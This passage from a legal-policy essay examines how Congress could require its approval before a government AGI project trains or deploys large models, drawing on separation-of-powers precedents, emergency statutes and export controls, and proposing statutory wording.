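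Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials support the request, partly because they fear the ruling will discourage companies from building safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

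A contractor that refused to join an unapproved run would be in a stronger legal position than Anthropic was, because a promise to allow all lawful uses does not cover an illegal one. But under the September ruling it might still be vulnerable if it built the refusal into its product, for example with software that would not start a large run without proof of approval. The statute should therefore forbid agencies to penalise a company for refusing or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to take part.

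One company's refusal would achieve little if another took the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from". Penalizing vendors for work Congress hasn't approved would give all of them the same reason to refuse.

### Why Congress cannot hold the key

Congress might prefer to enforce the requirement with a technical control rather than through the courts. Engineers could design the data centre so that a large run would start only after an officer of Congress turned a physical key or entered a digital code. The officer would do so once Congress had enacted a joint resolution.

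*Bowsher v. Synar* is an obstacle to giving an officer of Congress a key to the machine. Under the 1985 deficit law, the comptroller general calculated spending cuts that the president then had to order. The Supreme Court treated even the calculation as executive work, because it meant interpreting the law in a way that bound the president. An officer with a key would decide whether an approval covered a particular run and would control a machine that belonged to the executive branch. If the officer could block a run for any other reason, the key would also be a legislative veto.

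An executive official could hold the key instead, with a duty to use it only after a joint resolution became law. The president could overrule or replace that official, as he could with sealed weights, but someone would still have to break an obvious rule to start the run, knowing the penalties.

Congress could also receive a live record of the site's power use and each use of the key. Collecting information is part of making laws, so *Bowsher* would be a much weaker objection to a monitor that could not stop the machines.

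### Clauses that would give a court time to act

These clauses would give a court the best chance of ruling before much of the run was complete:

1. The energy secretary must publish the size and start date of every covered run 30 days before it begins, and name the joint resolution that approves it.
2. Anyone whom an unapproved run injures or is about to injure may sue the officials and contractors responsible. Either chamber may sue by majority vote. No other law removes these rights.
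3. A contractor or employee ordered to work on a run may ask the court whether it is lawful before obeying. Nobody may punish them for asking, or for refusing to work on an unapproved run.
4. Three judges of the federal district court in Washington must rule within 14 days. Any appeal goes directly to the Supreme Court.
5. If the court finds a covered run and no joint resolution, it must order the run to stop at once, and the run must stay stopped during any appeal.
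6. The judges may read classified evidence in private. If the department will not explain what a very large site is doing, they may presume that it is a covered run.
7. Nobody may keep or use the weights from an unapproved run, except as evidence.

The second clause names officials because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president and courts usually avoid giving him direct orders. In 1952, for example, the steel companies sued Truman's commerce secretary rather than Truman himself.

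If the Energy Department published its notice on 2 May and a contractor sued on 5 May, the judges would have to rule within 14 days, by 19 May, before the run began. If the department gave no notice and the contractor sued three weeks into the run, the ruling would come by day 35, with about a quarter of the training done. By then the department would probably have claimed that the president had constitutional authority to proceed, and the judges would have to decide that too. The Supreme Court can also move quickly; it decided the TikTok case 30 days after agreeing to hear it.

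## Whether a president could lawfully proceed without approval

If a contractor sued over an unapproved training run, the Energy Department could argue that the statute was unconstitutional and that the president was free to ignore it. To win on that argument, the department would have to show that the president had a preclusive power, which is one that Congress may not limit by statute. Presidents have a few such powers. For example, Congress cannot forbid a pardon, because the Constitution leaves pardons to the president. No court has decided whether the president has a similar power over an AI project, and the answer would probably differ between training a model and using it in battle.

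### Acting against a statute

Harry Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to keep them running through a threatened strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that authority, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Lawyers mostly cite the case for a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had earlier been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

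1. Congress has authorised the act. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can give him. A run that Congress had approved would be in this category.
2. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the act. The two branches may share the power, or it may be unclear who has it, and events often settle the matter. An AGI project that Congress had never addressed would be here.
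3. Congress has forbidden the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". The Energy Department's run would be here if the statute required approval and Congress had not given it.

When a president defies a statute, a judge applying Jackson's test starts with the president's own constitutional powers and subtracts whatever Congress may regulate. The president wins only if the remaining powers cover what he did. Truman had no remaining power to take over private plants, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could do so, and he had used none of them.

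A president who started a training run without Congress's approval would be in a weaker legal position than Truman was when he seized the steel mills. Justice Jackson had to infer from other laws that Congress did not want the mills seized, whereas an approval requirement would expressly forbid an unapproved run.

Presidents sometimes disregard a law before any court has ruled on it. Walter Dellinger, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under Bill Clinton, advised in 1994 that a president may do this if he believes the law is unconstitutional and the Supreme Court would probably agree. Dellinger added that presidents have a special responsibility to resist laws that intrude on the powers of the presidency. His test is fairly strict, but the president's own lawyers decide whether it is met.

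### The president's case

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns", and many lawyers have accepted some version of that rule. If AGI is a weapon, as Aschenbrenner argues, the president could claim that arming troops with it is part of command.

John Yoo took this argument furthest. As a Justice Department lawyer, he advised two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that no statute could limit the president's decisions about the method, scale and timing of the military response. Those decisions, he wrote, were "for the President alone". In January 2009, shortly before George W. Bush left office, the department rejected some related claims from that period, including one that Congress could not regulate the detention of captured fighters.

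Even Yoo holds that Congress can stop a war by refusing to pay for it. On his view, Congress could also refuse to pay for the Energy Department's million chips.

The president could also present the project as foreign policy, because it would affect the balance of power with China. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), a case about machine guns sold to Bolivia during a war, the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. But Congress had authorised the arms embargo, so the Court did not have to decide what a president could do against Congress's wishes.

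In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could disregard an act of Congress. The law let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded on their passports as their place of birth. The State Department refused to record it because the United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city. The Court said the president could defy the law only if he held a power that was both "exclusive" and "conclusive", and it found that recognising foreign governments was such a power.

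*Zivotofsky* shows that a president can win against an express statute, but it would be of limited use to an AGI project. It concerned the recognition of governments, a formal act that the United States must perform with one voice, and training a model has little in common with that. The Supreme Court (2015) also declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as letting the president alone determine all foreign policy. The justices added that "any number of laws" may bind him in other areas of foreign affairs, a passage quoted in *Instant Analysis* (Blackman, 2015). *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power* nevertheless finds that *Curtiss-Wright* still influenced the opinion as a whole, and a president's lawyers would certainly cite both cases.

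The president's most serious argument is that he must protect the country from attack. Most lawyers accept that a president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. Dehn (2012) describes a broader theory, under which the president may do anything necessary to counter an imminent threat to the nation's existence, and notes that the courts have never clearly addressed it. A president could say that a more advanced Chinese system was such a threat, but this argument would be stronger for deploying a finished model than for training one, because a large training run takes much longer than a vote in Congress.

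Finally, the president could rely on his control of the executive branch, which the Supreme Court strengthened in *Slaughter*. The project's staff work for him, so he could argue that Congress may not interfere with how he directs them. But the right to choose and direct officials does not include a right to order them to break the law. Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, make this distinction for the armed forces. They think Congress could not put a general in charge of a war and protect him from the president's orders, but they find much less support for the idea that Congress cannot restrict what the president orders. Under an approval requirement, the president would still direct everyone on the project, but no one could lawfully train or deploy a system without Congress's approval, even on his orders.

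### Congress's case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, provide a navy and make rules for governing both. Congress also controls spending and makes the rules for federal property, which would include the project's chips and any weights the government owned. Jackson wrote that only Congress can give the president an army to command. He also thought nobody would doubt that Congress could take over war supply as a government enterprise, and a government AGI project would resemble such an enterprise. He added that the president is not commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

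The Supreme Court enforced a congressional limit on military action as early as 1804. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration ordered captains to seize ships sailing from those ports as well. Following that order, Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship he mistook for American. In *Little v. Barreme*, the Court held that the order did not make the seizure legal and that Little had to pay damages himself. An official who started an unapproved training run on the president's orders could face a similar judgment. Congress later reimbursed Little, however, and a friendly Congress might do the same for the official.

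*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) is the leading modern case. Bush had ordered a military commission to try Salim Hamdan, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who had been Osama bin Laden's driver. The Supreme Court held that the commission's procedures violated a statute on military justice, and wrote that the president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly placed on his powers in wartime. But the Court also quoted Chase's remark about the conduct of campaigns. Barron and Lederman criticise it for this because presidents' lawyers would use the quotation to support much broader claims.

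Their own argument rests on two centuries of practice. Congress has regularly told commanders what they could not do, sometimes in the middle of a war, and presidents have usually obeyed. They found no president before 1950 who broadly and unequivocally claimed a power over military operations that Congress could not limit. As of 2008, the Supreme Court had never struck down a statute for limiting a president's decisions about how to fight.

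One of their examples is Roosevelt's deployment of troops to Iceland. In 1940 Congress created a peacetime draft but banned sending draftees outside the Western Hemisphere, except to American territories. In 1941, with German submarines appearing near Iceland, Roosevelt wanted American troops to replace the British force of 20,000 there. The army was full of draftees, and reservists were under a similar restriction. General George Marshall complained that assembling enough eligible volunteers would disrupt about three regiments for every one he sent. Roosevelt sent marines and the soldiers he could lawfully use, about half the number Britain wanted, while his administration tried to persuade Congress to change the law. Congress lifted the restriction only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

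Roosevelt thought the deployment was vital to the country's security, and the law still constrained him. Iceland is therefore better evidence than most of the earlier precedents, in which presidents complied but expected to get approval. Roosevelt's situation was closer to that of a president who believes he needs an AI system that Congress has not approved.

Some of the record favors the president. In 1942, in a case about eight Nazi saboteurs, Roosevelt's attorney general, Francis Biddle, told the Supreme Court that a president repelling an invasion in wartime was not bound by statute. The justices avoided the question by finding that Roosevelt had followed the law. Barron and Lederman treat Gerald Ford's rescues in Southeast Asia, at the end of the Vietnam War, as the main modern exception to presidential compliance before 2001. They accept that a president might be justified in breaking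 a law if the nation's survival actually required it, or if Congress was not in session and he was acting in its place.

A president may also comply because he fears losing his next budget, without believing that he has to. Lederman (2008) acknowledged in *Youngstown Category Three* that almost all observers thought some laws directing the conduct of military campaigns would be unconstitutional, a consensus he and Barron were arguing against.

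The legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash argues that Congress can regulate military operations in detail. His view is useful here because he defends a strong presidency in other respects. He thinks the president should control executive officials and has wide authority over foreign affairs where Congress has not acted. The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that favours strict limits on federal power, republished a post calling his work the leading scholarship on Congress's power to declare a limited war.

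### From the data centre to the battlefield

The table applies these arguments to four things a government AGI project might do against the wishes of Congress.

| Act | President's best argument | Congress's main powers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre and the first models | The country needs them for its defence | Spending and federal property | Congress wins |
| Training the model in a covered run | A rival may finish first | Spending, federal property and supply of the armed forces | Congress very probably wins |
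| Using it in civilian agencies | He directs their staff | Creating agencies and setting their duties | Congress usually wins |
| Using it in combat | He commands the forces | Supplying and regulating the forces, and declaring war | Uncertain |

The president's claim is weakest for building a data centre. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, so he could not pay for one without Congress. His best precedent is from the spring of 1861, when Abraham Lincoln spent money without an appropriation to raise troops after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter. But Congress was not in session then, and it approved much of what he had done when it met that summer. A president who spent several years building a data centre could not say that Congress had been unavailable.

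Congress could defend a restriction on training almost as easily. Training takes place in the United States, on equipment Congress paid for, months before anyone could use the model against an enemy, so the restriction would not interfere with command of a battle. Congress has limited weapons development at a similar stage before. In 1992 it restricted nuclear tests, and George H. W. Bush obeyed although he thought the restrictions harmful.

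Retraining a model during a war could look more like military command than other training does. Suppose the armed forces were already using an approved model, and the enemy changed its tactics every week. Engineers might retrain the model each night on data from that day's fighting. If the statute made them wait for a vote each time, the president could fairly say that Congress was interfering in the campaign. These updates would usually need little computing, so the approval for military use could include a yearly allowance for them.

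The president's legal position improves once civilian agencies start using the model, because the law then affects how his subordinates do their work. A ban might intrude on powers that are his alone if he wanted the model to compare pardon applications or advise him on whether to recognise a new government. Those exceptions are narrow, because Congress creates the agencies that collect taxes and investigate crimes, and decides what they may do. Justice Jackson was willing to interpret the president's power to command the armed forces broadly when he used force against the outside world, but not when he turned it inward over a lawful economic dispute. Congress already forbids using regular troops to enforce ordinary laws without its permission, so it could presumably forbid using an AGI system to enforce them too.

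Intelligence work falls between civilian use and combat. In the Energy Department example, an agency wants to use the model to analyse intercepted communications. If the communications belong to people in the United States, Congress has the better case because it has regulated that kind of surveillance since 1978. If they come from an enemy's headquarters during a war, analysing them is close to commanding the troops who will act on the results.

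Combat is the hardest case because Chase's rule, if it is right, protects battlefield decisions from Congress. A statute that required a general to ask Congress before using the model to choose which of two hills to attack would be very vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A statute that barred the military from acquiring the model until Congress had approved it for military use would be much easier to defend, because it would govern what equipment the forces have and leave tactical decisions to the general.

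A court's ruling could also depend on the emergency. If missiles were on their way and only the unapproved model could intercept them, few judges would hold that the president had to let them land. The narrow emergency clause would permit using the model if the project had already tested it for missile interception, so the president would not need to claim a power to break the law.

### The dispute over using nuclear weapons first

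The closest existing debate about combat concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still respond to a nuclear attack. Congress has not passed the bill, so no court has considered it.

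Opponents regard the choice of weapon as a tactical decision. They ask whether Congress, if it may forbid one weapon in the middle of a war, could also forbid aircraft carriers or require a vote before each use of artillery. They also worry about deterrence, because an enemy with a large conventional army might attack an American ally if it thought Congress would hesitate.

Supporters reply that a nuclear first strike, unlike artillery, could turn a small war into one that killed millions of Americans, and that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to start a war. They also argue that the bill sets its rule in advance for every conflict, so Congress would not be directing a particular battle.

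The second of those replies works well for AI, but the first less so. Using a model to plan supply convoys in a war that Congress has already authorised does not start a new war. Congress could compare AI to nuclear war only for uses that might greatly enlarge a conflict, such as a cyberattack that shut down China's power grid, or control of nuclear weapons.

In another respect, an AI statute would be easier to defend than the nuclear bill. The armed forces already have nuclear weapons, and presidents have planned to use them since 1945. The Congressional Research Service observed that a limit on weapons already in the arsenal is more legally doubtful than a refusal to fund new ones. No government AGI system exists yet, so if Congress attaches the condition when it funds the project, it will not be restricting a system the president already has.

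At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, testified that officers could refuse an illegal order to launch. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know. A clear statute would at least help officers recognise an illegal order. It would also help an engineer whom the president had told to connect an unapproved model to a weapon, provided people rather than AI systems were still doing that work.

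### Claiming that Congress has already agreed

If a president's lawyers can find an older law that seems to permit the project, he may not need to claim that he can defy Congress. The dispute would then move from Jackson's third category to his first, where presidents usually win.

In 2006 the Justice Department defended George W. Bush's wiretapping without court orders by arguing that Congress had permitted it by authorising force after the September 11 attacks, although that law did not mention surveillance.

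Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, expects a president to rely on emergency powers in an AI crisis. In his example, an enemy uses AI to attack the power grid or the banks, and within hours the president invokes emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act and the president's own constitutional authority. The attack might be over in 48 hours, but the surveillance systems the president set up in response would stay. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its authorisation before the executive branch deployed highly capable AI, though he warns that a president could veto such a law or interpret it narrowly.

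The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill government orders for national defence before other customers' orders, allocate materials, services and facilities, and pay to expand production. He could use it to have an Energy Department order for a million chips filled first. But the act does little to regulate how a department uses the goods it obtains, so a general power to obtain chips should not override a specific ban on using them for an unapproved run. The president also could not easily use the act to take over a company's data centre, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

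The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) looks more promising for a president. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, he may "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Many data centres and AI companies have foreign investors, so his lawyers could argue that if a foreign fund owns some of a company's shares, he may compel the company to make its chips available for a training run.

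The Supreme Court has made that kind of argument harder to make. In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court (2026) held on 20 February, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The act lists many powers but does not mention duties or taxes, and no earlier president had used it to impose a tariff.

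The six justices agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim an extraordinary power. He rejected an exception for emergencies and saw no reason for a foreign affairs exception in a case about tariffs. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined those parts of his opinion (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026). The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and one of them, Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

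Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may affect delegated powers well beyond trade. The decision suggests that judges would be sceptical of a president who claimed that a few general words in a 1977 statute authorised an AGI project. But the ruling has limits, because the government conceded that presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime, and it did not defend these tariffs as an exercise of war powers. A president defending an AGI project would not make similar concessions. He might also argue that the major questions doctrine did not apply because he was running a government programme, not regulating the economy.

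Trump imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, limits such tariffs to 15 per cent and 150 days. If a ban ruled out only IEEPA, a president could likewise turn to another law, and 150 days is slightly longer than the Energy Department's run.

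Export controls, which restrict who may receive sensitive technology, offer a less obvious route. In 2026 the Trump administration used them to control the release of private AI models. An executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in its section on new models authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

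The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump, calls this a de facto licensing system and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. The Center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, since the model was unusually good at hacking. Either way, the president gained a large say over who could use the most capable models without asking Congress for a vote.

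Export controls could help a president avoid a federal training run, though they would not authorise one, because they restrict what private companies may transfer. If a company trained a model as capable as the one the Energy Department wants, the Commerce Department could block the model's public release and allow access only to approved partners, including the Energy Department. The government would then have the model without carrying out a covered run. Congress could still stop this by defining covered deployment to include models that the project obtains from companies, as well as those it trains.

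### How to draft for these arguments

No statute can stop a president from claiming a preclusive power, but Congress can make the claim less plausible. It could open the statute with findings of fact, such as that a covered run takes months, uses federal money and property, and produces a system that the government could use against its own citizens. Judges need not accept the findings, but the findings would counter the argument that there was no time to ask Congress, and would identify the constitutional powers the ban relies on.

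The ban should also name the president. Justice Department lawyers often read a general statute as not applying to him if it might limit his constitutional powers. The permanent rule suggested earlier covers any "federal officer, employee or contractor", and his lawyers could argue that this does not include him. He would still need other people to train the model, but they would have a better excuse for helping him if the ban arguably didn't cover him.

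A funding condition would strengthen Congress's legal position as well as its practical one. A president who spent money in breach of the condition would violate the Constitution's rule on appropriations, and general authority to command the armed forces does not include authority to spend without an appropriation. The condition would be weaker against uses of the system that fall within the president's exclusive powers. The Justice Department has long argued that Congress may not use its control of money to take over a power it could not regulate directly, so a court might reject a condition that cut off the salary of anyone who used the model to advise on pardons.

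Battlefield use needs the narrowest wording. One possible clause is:

*No person may supply the armed forces with a covered system for use in military operations until Congress has approved it for that purpose. This section does not limit orders about how to use a system that Congress has approved.*

The clause would apply to the handover of the model, which happens before a battle, and would leave tactics to commanders. The statute should also provide that if a court strikes down the rules on combat, those on training and civilian use remain in force. Otherwise a president could challenge the combat rules, the weakest part of the statute, to invalidate the rest.

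That leaves the older laws. When Congress revised the surveillance act in 2008, it answered Bush's argument by providing that only an express statutory authorisation could permit surveillance outside the act's procedures. An AI statute could follow that model:

*No law enacted before this one authorises a covered run or a covered deployment. This includes the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the export control laws and every authorisation to use military force. A declaration of emergency does not suspend this section.*

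Naming the laws leaves less room for interpretation, and the general words before them would cover a substitute such as section 122. The clause would not stop the president from using the Defense Production Act to buy chips or IEEPA to freeze a hostile government's money. He could also sign the bill while announcing that he considered parts of it unconstitutional, as presidents often do. Congress would then know which parts he might ignore and could withhold money for the project until he agreed to comply.
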